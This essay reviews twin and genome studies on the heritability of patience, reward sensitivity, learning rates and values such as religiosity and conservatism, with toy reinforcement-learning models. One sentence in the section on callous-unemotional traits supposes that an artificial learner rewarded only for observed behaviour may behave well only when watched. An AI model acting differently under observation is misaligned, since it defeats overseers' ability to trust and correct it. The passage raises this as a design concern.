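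With the discount factor in the lunch example, each day of delay reduced a reward's value by the same proportion. In this formula, the first days reduce it most, so people can change their minds as a reward comes closer. If both payments are moved 60 days further away, the 50 dollars is worth 12.50 to the impatient person and the 100 dollars about 18, so they plan to wait for the larger sum. Sixty days later, when they can have the 50 dollars immediately, they take it.

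Andrey Anokhin and colleagues published the first evidence that discounting is heritable in humans. In *Heritability of delay discounting in adolescence* (2011), they let young twins choose between 7 dollars immediately and 10 dollars in a week. By the formula, anyone who took the 7 dollars had a k above about 0.06. Heritability of the choice was 30% at age 12 and 51% at age 14, and the same genetic factors seemed to influence it at both ages.

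A single choice can only divide people into two groups, so *The genetics of impulsivity* (2015) used many. Its 560 twins, aged 16 and 18, chose repeatedly between 100 dollars later and a varying sum immediately. They included 134 identical and 142 fraternal pairs. The heritability of k, the rate at which a person discounts delayed rewards, was 35% at 16 and 55% at 18. A second measure, which doesn't assume that people follow the formula used to calculate k, gave 46% and 62%.

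These figures depend on how consistently people answer. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. Random fluctuation counts as non-shared environment, so a measure's heritability can't exceed its reliability. This is a modest problem for discounting. *Long-term test-retest reliability of delayed reward discounting in adolescents* (2015) reports two-year correlations of 0.67 for 126 people first tested at 16 and 0.76 for 111 people first tested at 18. Dividing the heritability of k by these correlations gives heritabilities of roughly 0.52 and 0.72 for the part of discounting that is stable over two years.

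DNA studies usually give lower estimates of heritability than twin studies. A genome-wide association study tests millions of genetic variants, one at a time, for an association with a trait. Researchers can use the same data to estimate DNA-based heritability, the share of the trait's variation associated with common variants. The difference arises because this estimate leaves out most rare variants and non-additive effects.

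*Genome-wide association study of delay discounting in 23,217 adult research participants* (Sanchez-Roige et al., 2018) studied customers of the DNA-testing company 23andMe. Common genetic variants accounted for about 12% of the variation in discounting, and one variant, in the gene GPM6B, passed the usual threshold for significance. The group later enlarged the sample to 134,935 people. *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci* (Thorpe, Cupertino et al., 2025) estimated the DNA-based heritability at 9.85% and found 11 regions of the genome associated with discounting. The 2018 variant did not replicate, and the researchers think it may have been a false positive.

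The participants in both studies had mainly European ancestry, and 23andMe's research participants are older, richer and more educated than the general population. *Genome‐Wide Association Studies of Delay Discounting and Impulsive Personality Traits in Children* (Deng, Elsayed and colleagues, 2025) estimated DNA-based heritability at 0.20 in 5,548 children aged 9 and 10. The standard error was 0.10, so the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.40.

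Thorpe and colleagues also calculated genetic correlations, which measure how far the genetic influences on two traits coincide. A genetic correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of genetic variance the traits have in common. Discounting had significant genetic correlations with 73 of the 109 traits they tested. The correlation between steeper discounting and years of education was −0.57, so the two shared about a third of their genetic variance (0.57² = 0.32). The 2018 study had estimated this correlation at −0.93, an example of how unstable such estimates can be in smaller samples. Steeper discounting was also genetically correlated with intelligence (−0.39), household income (−0.43), smoking (0.32) and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (0.33).

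To test whether inherited differences in patience merely reflect intelligence or schooling, the researchers statistically removed the genetic variance that discounting shares with education, intelligence and executive function (the skills people use to plan and control their behaviour). Of 70 genetic correlations between discounting and other traits, 19 remained. The correlation with failing to plan ahead fell from 0.48 to 0.24, and the correlation with taking up smoking fell from 0.32 to 0.12. Patience seems to have an inherited component beyond cognitive ability and education, although much of its genetic overlap with other traits disappears after this adjustment.

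### Sensitivity to reward and risk

People may also differ in how strongly a given reward affects them. In *The heritability of hedonic capacity and perceived stress*, Bogdan and Pizzagalli measured this behaviourally, with a task in which correct answers sometimes earned a reward. But they tested only 20 identical and 15 fraternal twin pairs, and described their study as a proof of concept. With 20 pairs, an observed twin correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77, which is compatible with almost any conclusion about heritability.

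Questionnaires are easier to give to large samples. On behavioural activation scales, people rate how eagerly they pursue the things they want. Among adolescent twins in Wisconsin, scores on another questionnaire, about pleasure in other people's company, were moderately heritable. In *A longitudinal twin study of the association between childhood autistic traits*, anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure, was 37% heritable at age 16. *Novel genome-wide associations for anhedonia, genetic correlation with psychiatric disorders* describes evidence linking anhedonia to the structure and activity of the brain's reward circuits.

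However, people's answers to such questions also depend on their circumstances. A teenager whose classmates bully him may report little pleasure in company even if he started out as sociable as anyone. His answer reflects what he has learned to expect as well as how his brain responds to friendly faces.

Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning* that the behavioural tasks used to study blunted responses to reward had not separated weak sensitivity to reward from weak learning. In the lunch example, a woman who gets a reward of 10 from each bowl of noodles and has a learning rate of 0.1 raises her value estimate from 0 to 1 after one lunch. Her sister, who gets a reward of only 5 but has a learning rate of 0.2, also reaches 1, so one lunch isn't enough to tell them apart. After ten lunches, their estimates would be about 6.5 and 4.5,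 and in the long run they would approach 10 and 5. Researchers therefore need many choices from each person to find out whether a difference lies in the reward function or in a learning parameter.

Even then, the results are not perfectly reliable. Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, tested 50 people twice, two weeks apart, on a game with four options whose payoffs kept changing. They fitted a learning model to each person's choices. The learning rates had good reliability, but sensitivity to reward and punishment had only fair reliability. A low heritability estimate for reward sensitivity could therefore mean that genes have little influence on it or that the task measures it poorly.

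Brain scans haven't solved this problem. Park, Chilver and colleagues (2024) say in *Heritability of cognitive and emotion processing during functional MRI* that earlier studies give compelling evidence for heritable brain structure but inconsistent results for brain activity during tasks, possibly because samples were small and methods differed. Their own tasks tested attention, memory, self-control and responses to faces, so they bear only indirectly on reward.

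Risk tolerance is a separate parameter. Two people who like money equally and are equally patient may still choose differently between 40 dollars for certain and an even chance of 100. In *Heritability of risk-taking in adolescence*, Anokhin, Golosheykin and colleagues (2009) studied 752 adolescent twins to find out how genetic and environmental influences on risk-taking develop. Genetic studies of discounting give some reason to treat risk tolerance and impatience separately. Thorpe and colleagues found a slightly negative genetic correlation (−0.10) between steep discounting, or impatience for money, and sensation seeking, although the region most strongly associated with discounting, on chromosome 6, contains variants that earlier studies had associated with risk-taking.

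### How fast people learn

Jin, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Substantial Heritability Underlies Fairness Norm Adaptation Capability and its Neural Basis*, measured a learning rate and something close to a value in the same twins. The 48 identical and 45 fraternal pairs, aged 16 to 26, played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

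The twins always responded to proposals. Each received 48 offers, half from supposed human players and half from a computer. The twin's own payment was always about 10 yuan, but it made up anything from 4% to 50% of the total, depending on how much the proposer kept. The researchers assumed that people compare the share they receive with a norm, the share they expect from a fair proposer, and revise the norm after each offer from a human:

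new norm = old norm + learning rate × (offered share − old norm)

This is the rule from the lunch example, with a standard of fairness in place of an expected reward. Fairness sensitivity sets how much the comparison counts against the money:

value of accepting = (1 − sensitivity) × money + sensitivity × money × (offered share − norm)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two players start with a norm of 0.40 and a sensitivity of 0.9, and receive repeated offers of 10 yuan, 20% of the total. At first, accepting is worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and rejecting is worth 0, so both refuse. A player with a learning rate of 0.5 lowers the norm to 0.30 after one offer, which makes accepting the next worth 0.1. A player with a learning rate of 0.1 needs six offers before accepting becomes worthwhile. In a group where low offers are common, the fast learner would soon accept them, while the slow learner would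 reject them for longer, although both began with the same norm.

Jin and colleagues estimated heritability at 36% for the learning rate (95% interval 13% to 55%), 41% for the initial norm (18% to 59%) and 32% for fairness sensitivity towards human proposers (8% to 53%). The learning rate estimate depends on leaving the shared environment out of the model. When the researchers included it, the estimate fell to 25%, with an interval starting at zero. They preferred the simpler model because it described the data about as well with fewer assumptions, but a sample of 93 pairs is too small to rule out a modest influence of the home. Their method also recovered known learning rates from simulated choices, which supports the calculation but doesn't show that a person would have the same learning rate a month later.

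Another twin study found a weaker genetic influence on learning. Vellani, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the heritability of belief formation*, asked 184 identical and 80 fraternal pairs how likely they were to experience 40 misfortunes, such as robbery and card fraud. After each estimate, participants saw how common the event was among people like them, and they later estimated their risk again. The learning score measured how closely the size of their revisions matched the size of their errors. Its heritability was 15% (interval 1% to 29%). How negative people found the events was more heritable, at 35% (22% to 47%). This slightly favours the idea that people inherit differences in how they evaluate things more than in how they learn, but the gap might also arise because the learning score is noisier. The score also differs from a learning rate for rewards, since participants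 were revising beliefs about risk.

Jin and colleagues looked for some of the genes involved and found that people with certain variants of the dopamine receptor gene DRD2 tended to have lower learning rates and stricter initial norms. If this were right, the gene would affect both a learning parameter and a value. But the association with the learning rate fell just short of the usual significance threshold, and similar findings have been unreliable. *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* reports that studies of selected dopamine genes and discounting have been largely inconsistent, mainly because their samples were too small to detect small effects. In *Motivational learning biases are differentially modulated by genetic determinants*, none of the parameters fitted to people's learning differed significantly between dopamine genotypes. The discounting variant reported in 2018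 also failed to replicate, even though the 2018 study had more than 100 times as many participants as Jin's.

### From parameters to values

Heritable patience and learning rates make it possible for genes to influence values through them. To find out how much of the influence takes this path, researchers can extend the twin method to two traits and compare one twin's patience with the other twin's score on a value. Suppose that this correlation is 0.20 in identical pairs and 0.10 in fraternal pairs. Doubling the difference gives a genetic covariance of 0.20. If patience has a heritability of 0.50 and the value has one of 0.40, then:

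genetic correlation = 0.20 / √(0.50 × 0.40) ≈ 0.45

Squaring the genetic correlation between patience and the value gives 0.20, so one-fifth of the genetic variance in the value would overlap with patience, and the other four-fifths would need a different explanation. Random measurement error doesn't bias the genetic correlation, because it counts as non-shared environment, but it makes the estimate less precise. Studies that use unreliable tasks therefore need very large twin samples.

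The twin study of anhedonia includes this kind of calculation for another pair of traits. Of the 37% of variation in anhedonia that was heritable, 5 percentage points came from genetic influences shared with childhood autistic traits, only about 14% of the heritability. We would need to know how much of the heritability of conservatism or religiosity comes from genetic influences shared with patience, reward sensitivity and learning rates.

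The studies described here don't show whether discounting shares genetic influences with political, religious or moral values. Thorpe and colleagues report genetic correlations between discounting and groups of traits such as addiction, mental illness, cognition and physical health, but none of their groups covers these values. Estimating such correlations requires large DNA studies of both traits, and in 2022 Miller agreed with tailcalled that geneticists did not yet have very good ones for such values.

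In Jin's data on fairness, the initial norm and the learning rate correlated at only −0.18. If that correlation were entirely genetic, dividing it by √(0.41 × 0.36) would give a genetic correlation of roughly −0.47, and the learning rate would share about 22% of the genetic variance in the norm. The true overlap could be larger if genetic and environmental influences work in opposite directions and partly cancel out. Still, this calculation gives no reason to think that inherited differences in learning speed explain most of the inherited differences in what people consider fair.

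Zacharopoulos and colleagues found an association between a polygenic score for neuroticism and people's values. This fits Byrnes's view better, since an anxious person may find threats more punishing. But we can't tell from the association how much of the heritability of values the score explains.

Weak overlap with these parameters would not necessarily refute Byrnes, because most of the measures concern how strongly, how soon or how fast people respond to rewards in general, while his account depends more on which things people find rewarding. In the model of the party and the library, doubling both of a sociable agent's reward weights would raise its rewards from 6 and 2 to 12 and 4, and it would still go to the party. Overall reward sensitivity could therefore be perfectly heritable without affecting this choice.

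Patience would affect this choice only if one reward came later than the other. If the library's reward arrived after 30 days, a retiring agent with k = 0.05 would value it at 6 / 2.5 = 2.4 and still prefer it to the party's immediate 2. With k = 0.1, the agent would value it at only 1.5 and choose the party. Patience might matter in the same way to values that require long effort for a distant benefit, such as thrift or religious discipline. It seems less likely to explain why one patient person loves tradition and another loves novelty. To explain that difference, twin researchers would need to measure how rewarding twins find specific things, such as company, awe or the approval of authority, and compare the results with the same twins' values.

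### Could patience itself be learned?

Miller lists delay discounting among heritable human values, whereas in reinforcement learning it is a setting of the learning process. Both descriptions could be partly right, because a questionnaire about money doesn't directly measure an innate discount rate. People learn to want money, and whether waiting makes sense depends on whether they expect to be paid.

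Someone with an innate discount rate (k) of 0.01 would value a certain payment of 100 dollars in 30 days at 77 dollars today. If they have learned from experience that people keep such promises only 52% of the time, they will value the offer at 0.52 × 77 = 40 dollars. A psychologist will record a k of 0.05 and conclude that they are impatient. Twins might both give this answer because they inherited a high discount rate, or because they inherited something else that led to similar disappointments. In the second case, measured impatience would be heritable without any gene for discounting, just as divorce is heritable without a gene for divorce.

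There is some evidence that measured patience changes with circumstances. *Computational Perspectives on Cognition in Anorexia Nervosa* describes research in which patients with one form of anorexia discounted delayed money less than healthy people did, but their discounting returned to normal after they regained weight. Other studies of anorexia found no difference between patients and healthy people, so this evidence is weak. Thorpe and colleagues acknowledge that drug use can make people discount more steeply, that steep discounting also predicts drug use, and that social and economic circumstances can greatly affect how people discount. The strong genetic correlation between discounting and education is similarly ambiguous, because patient children may stay in school longer, or school may teach people that waiting is worthwhile.

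Researchers also find heritable differences in discounting in animals, which have no money or schooling, so we should not conclude that discounting is entirely learned. According to Thorpe and colleagues, mice without a working copy of the gene nearest to the failed 2018 variant differed from other mice in behaviour related to impulsivity. An animal can still learn from experience whether a delayed reward will arrive, but researchers can control its experience much more easily than a person's.

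*Genetic Propensity for Delay Discounting and Educational Attainment in Adults* reports that polygenic scores for adult discounting and for education are both associated with delay discounting in preadolescents. At that age, the genetic variants can't be acting through a university degree or years of smoking. They may affect an innate discount rate, or how a child gets on at school and at home. Part of the association may also reflect differences between families, which comparing siblings would largely remove.

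## How far similar innate rewards lead to similar values

Researchers can't yet measure a person's whole reward function, so they can't directly test whether people with matching reward functions have matching values. Identical twins are the nearest substitute. They have nearly the same DNA, so the genetic influences on their reward functions and learning parameters should be much the same. When identical twins grow up in different homes, we can see how much different surroundings make their values differ. Fraternal twins allow the opposite comparison, since they usually share a home but differ more in their genes.

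Neither comparison isolates rewards, because identical twins also have similar looks, health and abilities, which may make their values more alike.

### Identical twins raised apart

The best-known evidence comes from the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, which began in 1979. According to *Sources of human psychological differences* (1990), the study had by then given a week of tests to more than 100 sets of twins or triplets separated in infancy. Identical twins raised apart were about as similar in their social attitudes as identical twins raised together. If the home had a lasting effect on these attitudes, the twins raised together should have been clearly more alike.

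For identical twins who grow up together, the correlation is rMZ = A + C, where A is additive genetic effects and C is shared environment. Identical twins raised apart don't share a home, so C drops out and their correlation estimates heritability, including any non-additive genetic effects.

Waller, Kojetin and colleagues (1990), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religious Interests, Attitudes, and Values*, gave five measures of religiousness to 53 identical and 31 fraternal twin pairs raised apart, and two of those measures to 458 identical and 363 fraternal pairs raised together. They estimated that about half of the variation in each of the five measures was genetic. Bouchard, McGue and colleagues (1999), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic religiousness*, distinguished living one's religion (intrinsic) from using it for other ends (extrinsic). With 35 identical and 37 fraternal pairs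 raised apart, they found heritabilities of 0.43 for intrinsic and 0.39 for extrinsic religiousness.

These samples are small. A correlation of 0.43 in 35 pairs has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.67. Even a true correlation of 0.50 allows large differences between twins. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.50 means that both twins fall on the same side of the average in two-thirds of pairs, compared with half of pairs of strangers. Some of the remaining difference is measurement error, and some would exist even if the twins had grown up together.

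The separation was also incomplete. According to figures from Bouchard and colleagues, the identical twins spent an average of about five months together before they were separated. In total, they had been in contact for about 68 weeks and apart for nearly 35 years.

Adoption agencies might also have placed both twins in similar homes. To check this, the researchers asked participants how strongly the families they grew up in had emphasised morality and religion. The answers of identical twins raised apart correlated at 0.32, so their homes were somewhat alike. But among participants raised by unrelated people, this emphasis correlated at only 0.10 with intrinsic religiousness in adulthood. Similar homes can make twins similar only if the homes affect both twins, so the correlations multiply:

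0.32 × 0.10 × 0.10 ≈ 0.003

The similarity of the homes would therefore explain almost nothing. Even if the true effect were 0.27, about the highest value plausible for a sample of 127 people, the result would be about 0.02. This calculation covers only one aspect of the home, though it is the one most likely to matter for religion.

The same answers amount to a small adoption study. Among the 42 participants who grew up with their biological families, religious emphasis at home correlated at 0.53 with intrinsic religiousness. The correlation was much lower among people raised by unrelated families, which suggests that a large part of the 0.53 comes from genes that parents and children share. A study of biological families alone could therefore overstate the effect of a devout home. Devout adults may remember their childhood homes as more devout than they were, but that would raise both correlations,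 so it can't explain why one is so low.

Other study designs give similar results for religious fundamentalism. Koenig, McGue and Krueger cite a heritability of 0.41 from a sample of adult twins and adoptees, and 0.54 from a comparison of twins raised apart with twins raised together.

Joseph (2022), in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart*, objects that the 1990 paper left out the IQ correlations of the fraternal twins, who were the control group. He says that nearly complete figures published later show no statistically significant difference in IQ correlation between identical and fraternal twins raised apart. His objection concerns IQ, but studies of values need the same control group, because separated twins of both kinds shared a womb, were born in the same year and mostly grew up in similar cultures, which could make them more alike. For religiousness,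 Bouchard and colleagues did use the fraternal pairs, and a model with genetic influences fitted significantly better than one without. Turkheimer, who is himself sceptical of strong genetic claims, can think of hardly anyone besides Joseph who still argues that genes have no influence at all.

### What the surroundings supply

Findings by Hatemi and McDermott and by Eaves and colleagues suggest that genes influence how conservative or devout people are more than which party or church they belong to. If one identical twin were raised by Catholics and the other by Baptists, they might therefore be equally devout but attend different churches.

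Heritability estimates for church attendance are less consistent. Koenig and colleagues report one study that found a heritability of 0.26 for men and 0.34 for women, and another that found none among Australian men. This inconsistency is unsurprising, since attendance depends partly on devotion and partly on whether family and neighbours go.

People may therefore inherit an attitude that can attach to various objects. One candidate is traditionalism, a disposition to approve of and obey established authorities. Authoritarianism, religiousness and conservatism tend to correlate at between 0.50 and 0.70, and some psychologists treat them as this single trait (Ludeke, 2013). A person's surroundings would then determine whether the authority is a bishop, a king or a party secretary. Both Byrnes and Miller could accept this account.

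But traditionalism can't be the whole explanation for religion. In two samples cited by Bouchard and colleagues, authoritarianism correlated with intrinsic religiousness at 0.36 and 0.41, but with extrinsic religiousness at only about −0.10. Yet the two kinds of religiousness were almost equally heritable, so genes probably affect extrinsic religiousness in some other way. General personality traits don't seem to explain this heritability either, because their correlations with religiousness are usually small. These findings make it harder to explain religion by a few broad differences in temperament. Byrnes's view can account for them, but only if some innate rewards are more specific than those behind sociability or anxiety.

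### After leaving home

The behaviour geneticist Robert Plomin once concluded that religiosity shows no genetic influence. Bouchard and colleagues point out that his data came from young people still living at home, and that the family's effects diminish once children move out.

*Religious affiliation in twins and their parents* (Eaves et al., 1990) compared twins who lived together with twins who lived apart. Non-genetic influences on affiliation were much greater among those living together, and a moderate genetic influence appeared only among women living apart. Religious affiliation depends mostly on upbringing, but it may become somewhat heritable when people live on their own.

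Parents' influence on political attitudes may also fade. Parents had a clear environmental influence on authoritarianism in the study of adolescent and young adult twins, whereas Hatemi and McDermott found no strong influence of the childhood home on overall ideology. This is only a hint, because the two findings come from different people and different measures.

Koenig (2008) describes the years from 18 to 25 as a time when many people re-examine the religious attitudes they formed in childhood, with fewer constraints from their parents. A daughter who found church dull but had to attend can now stop, and a son from a secular family can join a church. Byrnes would say that young adults have more options for their reward function to select from. Miller would say that some adaptations mature only when people need them.

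If adaptations mature at a certain age, heritability should rise at that age whether or not people have moved out, but if new options matter more, it should rise mainly among those who have left home. The result on affiliation seems to favour Byrnes's reading, but twins who live apart are probably older on average, and twins who live together can influence each other directly. Comparing people of the same age would help but wouldn't settle the question, because genes also affect which surroundings people seek. Bouchard notes, for example, that people who score high on sensation seeking tend to end up in more dangerous environments. Such people may also leave home sooner.

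Heritability can also rise without any increase in genetic variance. Suppose the variance in some attitude at 16 consists of 2 units from genes, 3 from the home and 3 from everything else. Heritability is then 2/8 = 0.25. If the home's contribution falls to 1 unit by 25 and nothing else changes, heritability rises to 2/6, or about 0.33, although genes produce as much variation as before. Researchers should therefore report the amounts of variance at each age as well as the shares, so that readers can tell whether genetic variance grew or other variance shrank.

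### Options that people never meet

Nobody comes to value a way of life they have never encountered or imagined, so similar rewards can lead to similar values only if similar options are available. The party and library model shows how much incomplete exploration can matter for twins raised apart.

When every town has both a party and a library, the choices of identical twins correlate at 0.64, whether they grow up together or apart. When only half the towns have a library, identical twins raised in the same town correlate at 0.76. If each twin instead grows up in a separately chosen town, the average choice for sociable agents is 0.95 and for retiring agents 0.55, and the twins' correlation is:

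0.2² / (0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.21

The twins in each pair still have identical reward weights. But a shy agent in a town without a library goes to the party with everyone else, while its twin in a town that has a library spends its evenings reading. A researcher who saw only the correlation of 0.21 might conclude that innate preferences hardly matter, when the correlation is low because libraries are scarce.

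Differences in opportunity have less effect on obvious ways of behaving, because everyone has had the chance to try them by adulthood. But a twin who would love needlework may never try it, and the same could be true of joining an obscure religious order or a small political movement. We should therefore expect twins raised apart to be more alike in common attitudes than in rare commitments.

This also limits what the existing studies can show. Most samples come from one country and one period, so even separated twins usually had access to much the same churches, parties and newspapers. Their correlations resemble those in the model where every town has a library. Twins raised in different civilisations might be much less similar. *The evolutionary dance between culture, genes, and everything in between* (2022), a commentary on work by Uchiyama and colleagues, agrees with them that better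 measurement of how culture changes could reveal more about genetic effects on behaviour. For values, it would be especially useful to know what happens when an option first becomes available or disappears.

### How fast similarity falls as genes diverge

Fraternal twins raised together share a home but differ in their innate settings. If genetic effects simply add up, they should be half as similar as identical twins, apart from any effect of the shared home. For some traits they are much less similar than that.

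Neuroticism is Byrnes's main example. He quotes a large twin family study in which identical twins correlated at between 0.42 and 0.49, and ordinary siblings at between 0.07 and 0.14. Taking 0.45 for identical and 0.12 for fraternal twins, the usual formulas give:

A = 2 × (0.45 − 0.12) = 0.66

C = 2 × 0.12 − 0.45 = −0.21

A share of the variance can't be negative, so the model must be wrong. Byrnes's explanation is that neuroticism, like sports injuries, depends on combinations of gene variants, and fraternal twins share only about a quarter of the pairs. If D is the share of variance that comes from such pairs, and the home has no effect, the equations become:

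rMZ = A + D

rDZ = A/2 + D/4

The twin correlations give an additive genetic share (A) of 0.03 and a non-additive share (D) of 0.42, so nearly all of the genetic influence would be non-additive. But a small error in the correlations would change this split a lot. If the fraternal correlation were 0.17 instead of 0.12, A would be 0.23 and D would be 0.22.

A toy model shows how rewards could produce this pattern. Suppose people become anxious only if they inherit four tendencies, perhaps including a strong dislike of threats and a weak response to reassurance. Half the population has each tendency, and children copy each one from a randomly chosen parent. One person in 16, or about 0.06 of the population, has all four. If one fraternal twin has a tendency, the other has a 0.75 probability of having it too, so the chance that an anxious person's fraternal twin is also anxious is 0.75⁴, or about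 0.32. The correlation between fraternal twins is (0.32 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.06), or about 0.27. Half-siblings correlate at only about 0.10.

| Relationship | If the tendencies add up | If all four are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twins | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fraternal twins | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Half-siblings | 0.25 | 0.10 |

If chance events reduce the identical twins' correlation from 1 to 0.45, and the fraternal twins' correlation in proportion, the fraternal correlation falls from 0.27 to 0.12, as in the data for neuroticism. Four tendencies were chosen to fit those data, so the match isn't evidence for the model. But the model shows that siblings who share most of the ingredients of a trait can still differ in the trait. If values develop this way, a reward function roughly like another person's will often lead to different values.

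The evidence of such combinations is weak for religion. Bouchard and colleagues found near-zero correlations on some measures among fraternal twins raised apart, and took this as a sign of non-additive effects. But if the genetic effects were additive and heritability were 0.50, the expected correlation would be 0.25, and in a sample of 31 pairs the observed correlation could by chance fall anywhere between about −0.11 and 0.56.

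### Rival explanations and missing heritability

Identical twins may be extra similar because people treat them as identical, which would violate the equal environments assumption. If genetic effects on neuroticism were purely additive, the fraternal correlation of 0.12 would predict an identical correlation of 0.24. The observed correlation is 0.45, so special treatment would have to account for the other 0.21, almost half of the resemblance, which seems too much. Turkheimer reports that studies of twins whose parents wrongly believed they were identical or fraternal generally support the assumption, though he advises some scepticism. Identical twins raised apart, whom no parent treated as a pair, are also very alike in personality.

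Small samples are a more serious problem. According to *Genetics of Sexual and Social Attitudes*, dominance, a non-additive effect between the two copies of one gene, is practically impossible to detect in twin studies of most behaviour. When partners have similar attitudes, this also raises the correlation between fraternal twins, which can hide non-additive effects. Twin data alone can't separate the effect of partners' similarity from the influence of the home.

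Failing to find non-additive effects is weak evidence that they are absent. Polderman and colleagues found that 69% of the traits in their meta-analysis were consistent with purely additive effects. Turkheimer objects in *The Heritability of Everything* that a study of 20 twin pairs with correlations of 0.7 for identical twins and 0.2 for fraternal twins would count as consistent, because the sample is too small to rule out the additive model. Some researchers also disregard signs of non-additive effects. In McGue and Lykken's study of divorce, the fraternal correlation was much less than half the identical one, which made the estimated effect of the shared environment negative. They set that estimate to zero instead of treating it as a warning that the additive model might be wrong.

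*Comparing the biological and cultural inheritance of personality*, by Eaves, Heath and colleagues, used questionnaires from 29,691 Americans, including twins, parents, spouses, siblings and adult children, to calculate correlations for 80 relationships. The questionnaires covered neuroticism as well as attitudes to sex, politics and religion, so the same families can be used to test whether similarity falls faster for temperament than for values as relatives become more distant. Such results are harder to interpret. *Missing compared to what?*, a critical review, describes an earlier book in which Eaves and others reported a clear genetic component in personality and no trace of an effect from shared environment. Twenty-four years later, one of them wrote that the structure of personality was not the immediate result of either genetic or environmental factors.

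Twin studies give higher estimates of heritability than DNA studies do, and geneticists call the gap "missing heritability". Byrnes thinks that for height and probably intelligence, the gap is mostly a technical problem of small samples and unmeasured variants. For adult personality and mental health, he thinks most of it comes from non-additive effects. He cites a 2017 study by Hill and colleagues that tried to recover the heritability missed for technical reasons. This more or less closed the gap for intelligence and education, but not for neuroticism or extraversion.

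Several DNA studies found little sign of non-additive effects. Byrnes replies that they mostly examined traits like height and blood pressure, where he doesn't expect such effects, and that one of them reported that its estimates were too imprecise to show much. Another noted that it could not have detected a huge number of tiny interactions. These replies are reasonable, but they also make his explanation hard to refute. He does mention one case that fits it badly, depressive episodes, which have a lot of missing heritability even though their twin correlations show little sign of non-additive effects.

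Newer methods that read whole genomes can test whether rare variants supply the missing part. In *Missing Heritability Revisited*, Turkheimer summarises a review of these methods by the geneticist Sasha Gusev, which concluded that rare variants probably add little and that twin estimates were almost certainly inflated. The best current estimates, from comparisons within families, average about 0.3 across a wide range of traits. This is not an estimate for values, and Turkheimer warns against treating such an average as the true heritability of anything. If rare variants add little, the technical explanation is weaker, and the missing part could reflect errors in twin studies, as Gusev thinks, or interactions that DNA studies don't count.

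Some of these interactions may be between genes and households. *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability* describes a hypothetical gene variant that causes an allergy only in households that expose children to the allergen. Twins share a household, so a twin study would find the allergy 100% heritable. A DNA study of unrelated people would find a weaker association, because many carriers are never exposed to the allergen.

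The same thing happens in the model with too few libraries. Comparing twins raised in the same town gives a heritability of 0.43, but half of this comes from how an agent's weights combine with its town, so a DNA study of unrelated agents would find only 0.21. Incomplete exploration could therefore create missing heritability without any interaction between genes. But it can't explain the figures for neuroticism, because fraternal twins also share a home and should still be at least half as similar as identical twins.

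A direct test would compare two kinds of DNA estimate for the same trait. Some siblings share slightly more than half of their varying DNA and others slightly less, by chance, and one kind of estimate uses this difference. The other adds up the effects of single variants. According to *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, the sibling method counts interactions as genetic, as twin studies do, while single-variant methods count them as environmental. If the sibling estimate for religiosity were much higher than the single-variant estimate, interactions of some kind would be the likely reason. If both were low, the twin estimates would look inflated.

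### When concern for others is missing

Most of these differences are of degree, between people with ordinary human values. Callous-unemotional traits, which are a lack of guilt and of concern for other people's feelings, may involve the loss of something more basic. These traits are heritable, and on Byrnes's account one possible reason is that some children inherit a reward function that gives little weight to other people's distress or relief.

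Suppose that a boy has taken a toy from a crying girl and can give it back. Losing the toy costs him 2. Her relief is worth 3 multiplied by his concern weight, and praise from an adult, if one is watching, is worth 4:

reward for returning it = (concern weight × 3) + praise − 2

If the child's concern weight is 1, returning a toy gives him a reward of 5 when an adult is watching and 1 when nobody is, so he learns to return toys in both situations. If the weight is 0, the rewards are 2 and −2, so he learns to return toys only when an adult is watching. Adults may not notice any difference between him and other children. Designers who reward an artificial learner only for behaviour they can observe risk the same result.

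Two children with nearly the same reward function could learn opposite habits in private, even if neither completely lacked concern. A weight of 0.7 gives 0.1 when nobody is watching, while a weight of 0.6 gives −0.2. Real children meet many such situations with different trade-offs, so the contrast between them would usually be less sharp.

Heritability can't show that callousness develops this way. A child who responds normally to distress might inherit a tendency to pay little attention to other people's faces, and so rarely receive the reward that would teach concern. Drawing that child's attention to faces might help, but it would help much less with a child who lacked the reward itself.

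People can also receive the same diagnosis for different reasons. Byrnes thinks doctors apply the label of antisocial personality disorder to two rather different groups, one with intense anger and one with unusually low arousal. Someone in the first group may care about others when calm. Both groups could score the same on a questionnaire about rule-breaking, so genetic studies of concern for others should measure how people respond to other people's distress as well as whether they behave badly.

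## Why identical twins differ in their values

Identical twins who grow up together share parents, a home and nearly all of their DNA, yet they often disagree about what matters in life. *Beyond culture and the family* reviewed twin studies in which the non-shared environment contributed to every value. If people learn their values from innate rewards, we need to explain how twins with nearly the same genes for those rewards can end up caring about different things.

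### How far apart the twins are

A correlation is easier to picture as a distance. Suppose that scores on some value have a variance of 100. If we pick two strangers from the same population, the difference between their scores has a variance of 2 × 100 = 200. For twins whose scores correlate at r, it has a variance of 200 × (1 − r). The typical size of a gap is proportional to the square root of its variance, so:

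gap between twins / gap between strangers = √(1 − r)

If identical twins' scores correlate at 0.50, the typical difference between twins is 0.71 times that between strangers. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, strangers will differ by about 11 points on average and identical twins by about 8. The correlation would have to reach 0.75 for twins to differ by half as much as strangers.

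The table applies this formula to some of the correlations that Kandler and colleagues found in German twins aged 7 to 11, and to conservatism in the large Australian sample of adults.

| Value | Identical twins' correlation | Gap between twins, as a share of the gap between strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.19 | 90% |
| Hedonism (pleasure) | 0.25 | 87% |
| Self-direction | 0.38 | 79% |
| Conformity | 0.40 | 77% |
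| Achievement | 0.49 | 71% |
| Benevolence | 0.50 | 71% |
| Conservatism (Australian men) | 0.60 | 63% |

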